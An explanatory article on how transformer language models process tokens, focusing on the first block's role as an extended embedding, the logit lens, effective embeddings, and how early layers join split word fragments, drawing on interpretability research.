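# What the first and last layers of a transformer language model do

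## How does a transformer get from tokens to next-token probabilities?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A chatbot produces an answer by repeatedly running such a model, picking one piece according to the probabilities and appending it to the text. The model is a stack of near-identical layers, with 12 in the smallest GPT-2 (a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019) and 32 in Meta's Llama 2 7B. Each layer adjusts the vectors (long lists of numbers) that represent the pieces of text.

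Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, have taken a particular interest in the first and last layers of this stack. The first layers receive vectors that encode little more than the identity of individual tokens, and the last layers must produce vectors that can be converted directly into predictions.

### From text to vectors

Take the unfinished sentence "The mathematician proved the", which "theorem" would complete nicely. A tokenizer, a separate program with a fixed vocabulary, first cuts it into tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer has 50,257 of them and uses byte-pair encoding, a method that starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges whichever adjacent pair is most frequent in a sample of text. Common words end up as one token and many rarer words come apart. One fragment in GPT-2's vocabulary is "mathemat", which turns up in a list of neighbouring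 tokens that Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compiled from GPT-2 medium. So suppose the sentence splits like this:

The | mathemat | ician | proved | the

(The split is for illustration. Where a given tokenizer really cuts this word depends on its merges, and even on spaces: GPT-2's tokenizer treats a word at the very start of a text differently from the same word after a space.)

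Each token has an integer ID, which selects one row of a learned table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding. In Pythia, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI built for research on language models, a row has 512 numbers in the smallest model and 4,096 in the one with 6.9 billion parameters. Embedding tables can hold most of a small model's parameters. In the smallest Pythia model, fewer than 19 million of the 70 million parameters lie outside them (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*).

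The lookup does not depend on context. In this example, "mathematician" has no single row, and the row for "ician" is the same whether "mathemat" or "polit" comes before it.

### What a block adds

From here on the model keeps one running vector per position, and each block changes it only by adding something. Writing $h^{(l)}$ for the vectors that enter block $l$,

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + F_l(h^{(l)}),$$

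where $h^{(0)}$ holds the embeddings and $F_l$ is whatever block $l$ computes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and blocks affect one another only through what they add to it. Unrolling the equation gives the final vector as a plain sum, the embedding plus the output of every block. Nothing overwrites the embedding. It stays in the sum unless some later block adds a vector that cancels it.

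$F_l$ has two parts, attention and an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), and they differ in what they can use. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies the vector at position $i$ by one learned matrix to get a query $q_i$, and the vector at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ by another to get a key $k_j$. The match between the two sets a weight,

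$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h})},$$

with $d_h$ the length of the query. The weights at each position add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, passes it through two more learned matrices, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$. A head that puts most of its weight on the preceding position would, at "ician", add a transformed copy of the vector for "mathemat". Without some such head, nothing computed at "ician" could depend on which fragment came before.

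The restriction to $j \le i$ is the causal mask. Models that use this mask and consist only of this stack, such as GPT-2, Llama and Pythia, are called "decoder-only".

The MLP does the opposite job. It transforms the vector at each position separately, with no access to the others:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = g(h\,W_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}.$$

The first matrix usually expands the vector to about four times its width, $g$ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number separately, and the second matrix brings the result back to the original width. Each number in the expanded vector is a neuron. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron as detecting a pattern and then adding a vector to the stream. One column of $W_{\text{in}}$ determines which input vectors activate the neuron, and one row of $W_{\text{out}}$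 is the vector it adds.

Both parts work on a normalised copy of the stream. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 uses RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean.

### In sequence or in parallel

GPT-2 and Llama run attention first and let the MLP work on the result. Writing $N_1$ and $N_2$ for the two normalisations, a block computes

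$$u = h + \text{Attn}(N_1(h)), \qquad h' = u + \text{MLP}(N_2(u)).$$

Pythia runs the two at once on the same input:

$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(N_1(h)) + \text{MLP}(N_2(h)).$$

The motive was speed. When a model is spread over many chips, the chips have to pool their partial results at each addition to the stream, and the parallel form needs one such exchange in the forward pass where the sequential form needs two. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, the report on an earlier EleutherAI model, put the gain in one codebase at 15% more throughput. (They had meant the two parts to share a single normalisation, and noticed the slip too late in training to start again. Later tests on small models found that it made no difference.)

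This changes what the MLP in the first block can compute, and the size of the change depends on where the model adds information about word order. In most other blocks, it probably looks like an engineering detail.

### Where position comes in

The attention formula above does not account for the distance between tokens or their order. Apart from the effect of the mask, shuffling the earlier tokens would not change the weight a query gives each key. Models therefore need a separate position signal, and designers have put it in different places.

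GPT-2 learns a second table of vectors, one per absolute position, and adds the vector for each token's position to the token's embedding before block 0. The table only goes up to the training length, so the model has no vector for later positions.

Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, adds nothing to the embedding. Inside every attention step it rotates the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ by angles proportional to $i$ and $j$. It treats the numbers in each vector as pairs, and each pair as a point in a plane that turns at its own rate: the first pair by one radian per position, the later ones more and more slowly. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, then

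$$(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j) = q_i \cdot R_{j-i}\,k_j,$$

because turning one vector by $i$ and the other by $j$ leaves only the difference between them. The score depends on how far apart the tokens are and not on where the pair stands in the text. Pythia and Llama use RoPE, and Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call it a core component of modern transformers.

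ALiBi (attention with linear biases), introduced in *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021), is cruder and needs no rotation. It subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance, at a rate fixed for each head before training. In a model with eight heads, the rates run from 1/2 to 1/256. The score for a token ten places back therefore drops by 5 in the head with the highest rate and by about 0.04 in the head with the lowest.

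General descriptions of transformers often mention only the first arrangement, which adds position information to the token embeddings before the first block. RoPE and ALiBi do not add it to the embeddings. Press and colleagues point out that both methods affect only the attention scores, so the vectors that attention sums carry no explicit position information either. In Pythia, which uses RoPE, every occurrence of "the" enters block 0 as the same vector, while in GPT-2, which adds position to the embeddings, the vector differs at each position.

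*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) notes that the output of Pythia's first MLP depends only on the current token, because Pythia adds no position vector to the token embedding and runs attention and the MLP in parallel. One could compute that output once for each vocabulary entry and store the results as a second embedding table. GPT-2's first MLP also receives the position vector and whatever attention has brought in from earlier tokens.

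| | GPT-2 small | Pythia 6.9B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 12 | 32 | 32 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Attention and MLP | in sequence | in parallel | in sequence |
| Position | learned absolute | RoPE | RoPE |
| Embedding and unembedding | one shared matrix | separate | separate |

### The one-position offset

After the last block, the model normalises the vector at each position once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the token at the next position.

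Training settles that. The probability of a whole text is a product with one factor per token, each conditional on the tokens before it. For the first three tokens of the example,

$$P(\text{The, mathemat, ician}) = P(\text{The}) \cdot P(\text{mathemat}\mid\text{The}) \cdot P(\text{ician}\mid\text{The, mathemat}),$$

and the model computes all the factors after the first in a single pass, one at each position. The causal mask keeps this honest, since the vector at position $i$ cannot depend on the token it has to predict. So the vector at "mathemat" starts as the embedding of "mathemat" and must end as a prediction of "ician". The vector next to it starts as "ician" and must end as a prediction of "proved". No step in the model shifts vectors one place to the right. Each stays in its own column from bottom to top, and its content has to change from a description of one token into a forecast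 of another.

Elhage and colleagues describe a model with no blocks, which looks up each token's embedding and multiplies it directly by the unembedding matrix. Because no information moves between positions, the model can at best reproduce bigram statistics, or how often each token follows each other token ("Obama" after "Barack" is their example). Despite its name, the unembedding does not undo the embedding even in this model. If it did, the model would predict that every token repeats itself.

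GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, an arrangement called tied embeddings, so a single row has to represent "ician" both as an input and as a candidate output. Biderman and colleagues gave Pythia two separate matrices, partly because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability research easier.

Besides helping to predict the next token, the vector at a position supplies information to later positions through attention. For example, the computation at "proved" may use the information that its subject was a mathematician. If the vector at "ician" came to represent only a prediction of the next token too early, that information could be lost. Only the last block's output is free of this constraint, because no attention step comes after it. Whatever that block adds at "ician" cannot affect any prediction in that pass except the one at "ician".

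### Tools for finding out what a block does

The architecture fixes what each part *can* do. Finding out what a trained block does takes measurement, and a handful of methods recur.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states (the values of the residual stream after a given block) to predict some property of the input. For example, a probe trained on the states after block 3 might predict whether a position is the end of a word. High accuracy means that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. A powerful enough probe may also have learned the task by itself, so Ferrando and colleagues recommend comparing it with baselines such as the same probe trained on randomised labels.

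Ablation tests more directly whether the model uses a component, by removing the component's output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, so if all of block 5 is ablated, the vectors leave it exactly as they entered. Mean ablation substitutes the average output over many texts, so block 5 adds the same vector for every input. The choice matters because if a block normally adds a large constant, zeroing its output removes that constant along with everything specific to the input. Later blocks then receive vectors unlike any that occurred in training, and the resulting damage may have little to do with the ablated block's particular job.

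Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. For example, suppose "politician" splits into "polit" and "ician". We can save the hidden state at "ician" after block 2 in a run on "The politician proved the", insert it at the same place in a run on "The mathematician proved the", and see whether the prediction moves away from "theorem". Both runs have the same token at that position, so any shift must come from information that attention had already brought there. The absence of a shift is harder to interpret, in ablation as well as patching, because later components sometimes compensate for the change.

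All of these interventions need a way to say how much the output changed. Entropy, $-\sum_w p_w \ln p_w$, measures how spread out a single distribution is: zero when one token has all the probability, and about 10.8 when GPT-2's 50,257 tokens share it equally. KL divergence compares two distributions,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p_w \ln\frac{p_w}{q_w},$$

and is zero only when they agree everywhere. The two can come apart. Say the intact model gives "theorem" 0.8 and "conjecture" 0.2, and an ablation swaps the numbers. The entropy is 0.50 before and after, while the KL divergence is 0.83: the damaged model is exactly as confident as before, about a different word. (KL divergence is not symmetric in general, so it matters which distribution comes first. By convention $p$ is usually the intact model's.)

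The logit lens and CKA also start from hidden states. The logit lens converts an intermediate state into a provisional prediction, and CKA measures how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs.

### Counting layers

Block numbers below start from 0, as in most model code. A 32-block model therefore has layers 0 to 31, and layer 1 is the second block.

Papers number layers differently, and some are inconsistent within a page. Ferrando and colleagues count from 1, so their layer 1 is layer 0 here. Lee and colleagues call the final hidden state $h^{L-1}$ in a model of $L$ layers, but their update rule starts from $h^0$ and ends at $h^L$. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, place a process at "Layer 1" of Llama 2 7B, which could be the first or second block, depending on where the count starts. An off-by-one error is harmless in the middle of a 32-block stack, but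 at the bottom it can lead readers to confuse a block that receives bare embeddings with one whose input has already been mixed by attention.

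## What does the first block do to a token's embedding?

The first MLP in Pythia depends only on the token at its own position, so its output is effectively a second embedding table. In the June 2025 revision of their paper, Lad and colleagues extend this idea to all of block 0 and to models from five families, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. They write that block 0 is "*only* a function of the current token" and describe it as an extension of the embedding rather than a normal layer. On their account, it moves each vector from the basis of the embedding to that of the residual stream, meaning that later blocks read different directions from the ones the embedding table uses to store tokens.

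They infer this special role from the fact that deleting block 0 does far more damage than deleting a block in the middle. This shows that later blocks rely on block 0's output, but not whether that output depends on the token alone or also on other tokens. A block that mixed in information from half the sentence could be just as indispensable.

### Can block 0 use other tokens?

Block 0 adds its attention output to the stream whether it runs attention and the MLP in parallel or in sequence, so it can use context in all of these models. In Pythia that context bypasses the first MLP, while in GPT-2 and Llama it also passes through it. (The exception is the first position of a text, which has nothing but itself to attend to.)

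Taken literally, the sentence is false. The 2024 version made a narrower claim, about the first MLP in Pythia, which is exactly true. In the revision, Lad and colleagues measured how much attention each layer puts on the few preceding tokens. They found that heads in the early layers are strongly biased towards nearby tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the broader claim.

The claim could still be a decent approximation, perhaps because the heads in block 0 mostly attend to the current token or add little compared with the MLP. One could check by collecting the vectors that leave block 0 for many tokens, each in many contexts, and measuring how much of their variance token identity explains. A share near 100% would support the claim as a rule of thumb, which the damage from deleting the block cannot do.

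### The effective embedding

Researchers who study circuits (small sets of heads and MLPs that together perform some task) ran into the same block from another direction. In GPT-2 small they kept finding that, where a circuit needed to know which token stood at a position, the output of the first MLP mattered more than the embedding did. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, therefore defined an "effective embedding" for each token $t$. They ablate the attention in block 0 and pass the token's row $E_t$ of the embedding matrix through the first MLP:

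$$\tilde{E}_t = \text{MLP}_0(N_2(E_t)).$$

Passing every token's embedding through the first MLP without attention gives a new table of 50,257 rows, the same size as the original embedding table. Each row depends on only one token, because attention has been removed. Such a table would be exact for Pythia, but it is slightly artificial for GPT-2, whose first MLP normally also receives information about position and context.

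There are two versions of the idea. One keeps the raw embedding and adds the MLP's output to it, as the residual stream does. McDougall and colleagues use the MLP's output alone, and justify this with an experiment they credit to Ryan Greenblatt. They took 3,000 documents from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data, and ran the model on the first 1,024 tokens of each. Then they ran it again, subtracting every token's raw embedding from the stream just after the first MLP had added its output. The average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so everything above block 0 can work without the raw embedding.

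So the embedding's presence in the sum does not mean that later blocks use it. If the first MLP had already cancelled the embedding, subtracting it again would have left a negative copy in the stream, which would probably have done some harm. The result fits better with a leftover that is small, or that later blocks ignore. The experiment does not show that the context-free table can replace block 0, because attention ran normally throughout and its contribution stayed in the stream.

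Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this idea earlier, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads near the top of the model, which they called name movers, appeared to copy a name from earlier in the sentence into the prediction. To test this, they took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP, multiplied it by the matrices each head applies to whatever it attends to, and decoded the result as a prediction. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with under 20% for an average head.

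This starting vector depends on context, because it comes from a real run and includes whatever attention in block 0 added. It was still a sensible starting point, since Wang and colleagues report from their initial investigations that the model did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP except the first.

McDougall and colleagues use the context-free table to explain one head, the eighth of the twelve in block 10 of GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict another "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that token's logit, which makes "war" more likely. They call this copy suppression. If the explanation is right, attending to any token should lower that token's logit. They checked this for the whole vocabulary, without running the model on any text, by multiplying each effective embedding by the head's matrices and then by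 the unembedding. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. The prediction also held rather well on real text, where a token that received more than 10% of the head's attention was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of cases.

The same head also shows why the raw embedding would be a poor choice here. GPT-2's embeddings are tied, so the row for "love" in the embedding table is also the vector that raises the logit of "love". If the stream carried tokens in that form, the same vector would represent both "this position holds *love*" and "the next token will be *love*", and a head could not distinguish them. In the trained model, the two are represented differently. McDougall and colleagues gave the head an unembedding vector as its query, to represent a prediction, and effective embeddings as its keys, to represent tokens in the context. For 95.7% of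 the vocabulary, the best-matching key belonged to the predicted token. The match was much weaker when the query was also an effective embedding. So the head attends specifically to a token in the context that the model is about to predict.

The effective embedding still leaves out much of what the head reads. McDougall and colleagues took the cases where the head helped most and kept only the part of each key that pointed along the token's effective embedding. Attention on the important tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. They then tried a richer substitute, the stream just before the head when every head in the model could attend only to the current token and the marker that opens the text. The median loss shrank to 0.06. Evidently, blocks after the first continue to process the token by itself, and some of what the head reads comes from context.

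### The jump in the logit lens

*interpreting GPT* (2020), the blog post that introduced the logit lens, applies the final normalisation and unembedding to intermediate states of the largest GPT-2, which has 48 blocks. The state after block 0 already looked more like the model's final output than like the input, and the change from there on was smooth. The author, who writes as nostalgebraist, had expected early states to decode to the input token and late ones to the next token, with a gradual flip somewhere in between.

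A good part of this jump comes from where the measurement starts. Because GPT-2's embeddings are tied, decoding a raw embedding puts nearly all the probability on the token it came from. As a forecast of the next token that is dreadful, and KL divergence penalises confident errors without limit. The post's colour scale stopped at 30, and the largest values lay far above it. Now compare a distribution $u$ that gives all $V$ tokens the same probability. Its divergence from the final prediction $p$ is

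$$D(p\,\|\,u) = \ln V - H(p) \le \ln 50{,}257 \approx 10.8,$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of $p$. (In bits, the limit is 15.6.) A block that merely stopped predicting a repeat, and knew nothing whatever about the next token, would therefore produce a huge drop on that plot.

Commenters on the post suggested measuring from the input instead, and nostalgebraist added the result. The jump after block 0 was still there but far smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and a rare word, "plasma", was preserved unusually well. The post's original phrase, "input discarding", was therefore too strong. The lens also reads only the directions that the unembedding uses, so a token it no longer detects could still be perfectly readable in other directions. The copy-suppression head seems to rely on this. One commenter proposed training a linear model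 to reconstruct the input from each layer, which would detect tokens that the lens misses in this way.

Another commenter found the jump unsurprising, arguing that an embedding is a forecast from a single word and that block 0 brings in hundreds of words of context. Lad and colleagues claim nearly the opposite. In the plots, three commas from one passage had very different trajectories, which hints that context plays a role. But GPT-2 also gives each comma its own position vector, and that could explain the difference. Nobody in the thread tried running the lens after block 0 with attention switched off, which would show how much of the jump is due to the token alone.

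### Why would a model need the conversion?

The first block probably moves a token's vector away from its original embedding because of tied embeddings, which McDougall and colleagues mention when they introduce the effective embedding. In a model with no blocks, tying makes the score for token $b$ after token $a$ (ignoring normalisation) $E_a \cdot E_b$. This is also the score for $a$ after $b$, so the model cannot represent the order of the two tokens. $E_a \cdot E_a$ also tends to be large, so the model leans towards repeating every token. Some component has to turn the vector away from the original embedding, and an MLP in the first block is well placed to do it.

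When a model uses one matrix for both its input and output embeddings, known as tying, that matrix ends up looking more like an output matrix. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared two training runs of OLMo-1B, a small open model, one with tied embeddings and one without. They fitted a linear map from one matrix to another, then measured the average cosine similarity between matching rows. The tied matrix scored 0.719 against the untied model's output matrix and 0.525 against its input matrix. When they compared GPT-Neo 2.7B (tied) with Pythia 2.8B (untied), the scores were 0.637 for the output matrix and 0.507 for the input matrix.

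The reason seems to be that every position in the training text adjusts the scores of the whole vocabulary, while an input row gets a training signal only where its own token occurs. Lopardo and colleagues found that about 70% of the gradient reaching the tied matrix in the first 1,000 steps came from the output side. When they multiplied the input side's gradient by five, the tied matrix's similarity to the untied input matrix after 10,000 steps rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the output matrix fell from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are very small and come from one run per setting.

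None of this shows that the first MLP serves to repair the damage. Lopardo and colleagues report that early states in tied models are harder to convert into the final prediction, even with a learned correction for each layer. The remaining KL divergence at the input was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo and 7.0 in the untied one, and the gap narrows over the following layers. But this describes only how the tied model starts out, and they concede that later layers may make up for it.

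Tying the embedding and unembedding matrices cannot be the whole explanation, because deleting block 0 is also catastrophic in Pythia, which keeps them separate. Many of the larger recent models also keep them separate. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 as untied, and Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 among the smaller models that still tie the two matrices.

The length of a token's embedding may matter as well. Every block works on a normalised copy of the stream, so doubling the length of $E_t$ leaves the first MLP's output practically unchanged. If the embeddings are much shorter than that output, the MLP mostly determines the direction of the vector leaving block 0. This would explain why subtracting the raw embeddings does little harm to GPT-2 small. But the subtraction experiment is only indirect evidence, since it would give the same result if the embeddings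 were long and later blocks didn't use them. Comparing the lengths of the embeddings and the MLP's output would be a simple check.

The remaining idea is that block 0 supplies features of the token that the embedding table lacks, such as that "proved" is a past-tense verb. This is a weak argument about what a model can represent, because a table can hold any vector for any token. An untied Pythia could store the sum of the embedding and the MLP output in the table. The argument is stronger when applied to what a model learns easily. An MLP uses the same weights for all tokens, so it can learn a feature once and apply it to thousands of them, while the table has to learn it row by row.

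The evidence on untied tables is mixed. In the untied OLMo-1B, the input matrix still had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with its random starting values after 20,000 steps, compared with 0.56 for the output matrix. Lee and colleagues found that the untied Llama 3 models of different sizes arrange their output vectors similarly overall, but not their input vectors. These results suggest that the input table holds fairly arbitrary labels and that later layers add the meaning. But the input tables do hold some structure before any block has run. Each token's relation to its nearest neighbours was similar across the Llama 3 input tables, and *Kronecker Embeddings* reports that tokens cluster by typography in both tied and untied models.

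The OLMo pair would be a good test of how much of the first block's role depends on tying. If subtracting the raw embedding after the first MLP degrades the untied model but not the tied one, tying is probably why GPT-2 small can do without that embedding. If it degrades neither, the explanation must be something the two models have in common.

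## How do early layers join word fragments into words and names?

After block 0, the vector at "ician" still mostly describes that fragment. The model has to combine "ician" with the preceding "mathemat" before it can use the fact that the sentence is about a mathematician. Because of the causal mask, the last fragment's position is the first with access to the whole word.

Researchers call this joining detokenization. The term dates from 2022, when researchers found neurons in early layers that responded to words the tokenizer had split. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) recount in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* that one of these words was "Libertarian", split into "Libert" and "arian".

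A neuron like that shows that the two fragments have met by that layer, but attention has to bring them together first. Lad and colleagues looked for the heads responsible. They compared 16-token inputs whose last four tokens formed one long word, such as "circumnavigate", with inputs that did not end in such a word. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 attended from the last fragment back across the word, most strongly to its first fragment, and showed no such pattern on the other inputs. They call heads of this kind sub-joiners. (Attention weights show which positions a head draws on. They don't show whether the rest of the model needs what it brings.)

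### Signs that the fragments have merged

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found that information about earlier fragments fades from the vector at the last fragment. They trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to recover the token at a position and its neighbours. At ordinary positions, this information declines gradually from layer to layer. At the last fragment of a word like "northeastern", which Llama 2 receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", the probes' accuracy on both the current and the previous token drops steeply in the early layers.

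"Erasure" may be too strong a word, because a vector that represents "northeastern" still implies that the previous token was "he". But the probes were trained on ordinary text, where the stream probably holds the previous token in some other form, and they can't decode it from the word's representation. The result fits a change of format at least as well as a loss of information.

Feucht and colleagues also tried to use the effect to detect multi-token words and names. The average effect looks solid, but the detector looks much less reliable. They scored every sequence of tokens by how far the probes' confidence in its fragments fell between layers 1 and 9, with a penalty if confidence in tokens outside the sequence fell too. They then cut 500 Wikipedia articles into the highest-scoring pieces. For Llama 2 7B, 44.9% of the roughly 1,800 recurring sequences were multi-token words or names,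 but for Llama 3 8B only 5% were. Some of the gap arises because Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large, so fewer words need joining, and because the other sequences include longer units such as "gold medalists", as Feucht and colleagues point out. But the top sequence in one Llama 3 document was a full stop followed by "After the Games she commented" and a quotation mark, which is not a meaningful unit. The method also recovered fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text.

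Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested more directly whether the last fragment comes to represent the word. They first checked whether Llama 2 7B distinguishes words from nonsense. They took 10,000 multi-token English words and made nonwords by shuffling the fragments, keeping endings like "ing" at the end. They then used a classifier that labels the last fragment's hidden state by its nearest neighbours. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers and reached 89% around layer 13. On the second-last fragment of longer words, it reached only 61%. So the classifier isn't merely detecting fragments that often occur together, since the early fragments of a word do too.

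To identify which word a state represents, one experiment took words that Llama 2 stores as one token, split them at random ("cats" into "ca" and "ts"), and looked for the row of the input embedding table closest to the state at the last fragment. In 93.2% of cases, the closest row was the one for the original word in at least one layer. The rate at a single layer peaked above 80%, around layer 15. When the words had typos instead of splits, this rate reached about 40%.

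Words that really do take several tokens have no row to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues used *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), a method that copies a hidden state into the same model's run on a different prompt and lets the model continue. They prompted the model to repeat a word twice, with the copied state in place of the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B wrote out the correct word, fragment by fragment, 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state produced the correct word.

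Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has an inner lexicon, a set of words it can identify beyond those in the tokenizer's vocabulary. They also use the recovered vectors to add words to that vocabulary. The 22.6% of words that failed the test would then be missing from the lexicon, though the test could also have missed some that are in it. If the model can repeat a word from a single vector, that vector identifies the word, but a vector could also identify a word that the model fails to repeat.

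### A split word with a known answer

These experiments locate joined words but don't show which component joins them. Finding that component is easier if we know what the joined vector should be. To get that vector, Busigin and Pinter also start from words that the tokenizer keeps whole. For example, Llama 2 has a single token for "poor", but one can feed it "po" and "or" instead. The vector the model computes for the intact word is then the one that joining the fragments should produce.

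They call the agreement between the two canonicity. It is the cosine similarity

$$c = \frac{h_{\text{split}} \cdot h_{\text{whole}}}{\lVert h_{\text{split}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{whole}}\rVert},$$

where $h_{\text{split}}$ is the hidden state at the last fragment and $h_{\text{whole}}$ the state at the single token, both after the second-last block (layer 30 of Llama 2 7B). They avoid the last block because it reshapes the state for predicting the next token.

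A cosine could be high without affecting what the model does, so they checked it against the model's predictions. They ranked splits by canonicity and divided them into fifths. The most likely next token was the same for the split and the intact word 78% of the time in the top fifth and 24% of the time in the bottom fifth. The mean KL divergence between the two predictions was 0.09 in the top fifth and 1.86 in the bottom fifth.

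When the model fails to join fragments into a word, it treats the last fragment as the start of another word. It joins "sh" and "own" into "shown", with a canonicity of 0.96, but fails to join "show" and "n", with 0.29, even though that split separates the verb from its suffix. Its top continuation after "show" and "n" is "ights", as if the "n" began "nights". Similarly, "advance" and "d" leads to "raft" and "iet", as if "draft" or "diet" were coming, while "ad" and "vanced" leads to sensible continuations such as "technology".

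Busigin and Pinter acknowledge two inherent limits of canonicity. It compares a split word's hidden state with another of the model's own hidden states rather than with the word's meaning, so a split that supports good predictions through a differently arranged vector would count as a partial failure. The method also covers only English words that have their own token. This excludes rare words, technical terms and most names, which the model ordinarily has to join from fragments.

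### What attention carries and what the MLP adds

Busigin and Pinter built pairs of two-fragment words, each with one successful split and one failed split, and patched activations from the successful run into the failed one. They measured how far the failed run moved towards the successful run's word:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}},$$

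with every $c$ measured against the word in the successful run.

In 6,409 of the pairs, both words end in the same fragment. For example, the fragments "po" and "or" reconstruct "poor" well (0.91), but "err" and "or" reconstruct "error" badly (0.48). The embedding of "or" is identical in both runs, so any difference in the vector at that position must have come from the first fragment through attention.

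Patching a component of layer 0 at that position had no effect. Patching the attention output of layer 1, the second block, closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component in any layer. It raised average canonicity towards the source word from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the successful split. So a model that has just received "err" and "or" ends up with something closer to "poor" when given one vector from the "po" run. A vector from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap.

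The null result at layer 0 is about the best support for the claim by Lad and colleagues that block 0 depends on the current token alone. In Llama 2 7B, whatever information block 0's attention brings over from the first fragment seems to make no difference to which word emerges.

In the other 6,254 pairs, both words start with the same fragment. For example, "fo" and "lder" combine well into "folder" (0.94), while "fo" and "od" combine poorly into "food" (0.51). Attention has the same first fragment to draw on in both runs, and its layer 1 output at the last position was nearly the same within a pair, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for words that begin differently. Patching this output closed 1% of the gap, while patching the layer 1 MLP output closed 53%.

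The second figure may not show that the layer 1 MLP joins the fragments, because the two runs end in different fragments. The MLP's output in the "folder" run could carry only the information that the last fragment was "lder", and a later block could join the fragments. But block 0's MLP also supplies information about the current token, yet Busigin and Pinter report that only the layer 1 MLP patch produced a meaningful reconstruction in these pairs, which is evidence against this explanation. A patch from a word made of fragments like "ho" and "lder" would distinguish the two explanations more clearly.

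Three heads account for most of what attention contributes. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, and patching all three closed 39%, well above the sum of 24%. Nearly all of this effect depends on the value vectors at the first fragment, which are what a head copies when it attends there. Swapping the queries, keys or attention weights changed almost nothing. The heads evidently attend to the preceding fragment in both good and bad splits, but copy different information from it.

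The three heads' outputs point consistently towards the embedding of the intact word, but too weakly to be copies of it. Their mean cosine with that embedding is 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads, while two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. The strength of the alignment has a rank correlation of 0.52 with how well the split works. Busigin and Pinter describe attention's contribution as a nudge, which the MLP combines with the last fragment's own vector.

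Layer 1 attention seems to matter much more for split words than for other neighbouring tokens. Busigin and Pinter tried the same patch on 1,000 ordinary two-word sequences with a shared last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". Ordinary sequences have no intact form, so the researchers scored both kinds of input by similarity to the source run's own layer 30 state. The patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for ordinary sequences.

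### Does the model look the word up?

Kaplan and colleagues also describe two stages, but their second stage is retrieval. In their account, attention first gathers the fragments at the last position, and the MLPs then retrieve the word from the inner lexicon. Their account builds on earlier work that treats an MLP as a key-value memory, in which the key is the pattern a neuron detects and the value is the vector it adds.

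In Llama 2 7B, attention weights show the last fragment of a word gathering information from the first. Across 5,571 two-token words, the last fragment attended to the first more than a single-token word attends to the token before it, but only in the first two or three layers. In later layers, it attended to the first fragment less than a single-token word attends to the token before it. To look for retrieval of the full word, Kaplan and colleagues decoded the output of each MLP. They found the word in some layer 70% of the time, usually a few layers before it appeared in the hidden state.

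They then removed only the MLP outputs that decoded to the word, which came from about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could decode from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. This is a little circular, since they selected the outputs with the same decoder they used to measure the damage. Their other test avoids this problem. They split country names in two and had the model name each country's capital, which it did correctly 88% of the time. Removing the MLP outputs that carried the country's name lowered that to 41%, while removing the same number of MLP outputs at random lowered it to 74%.

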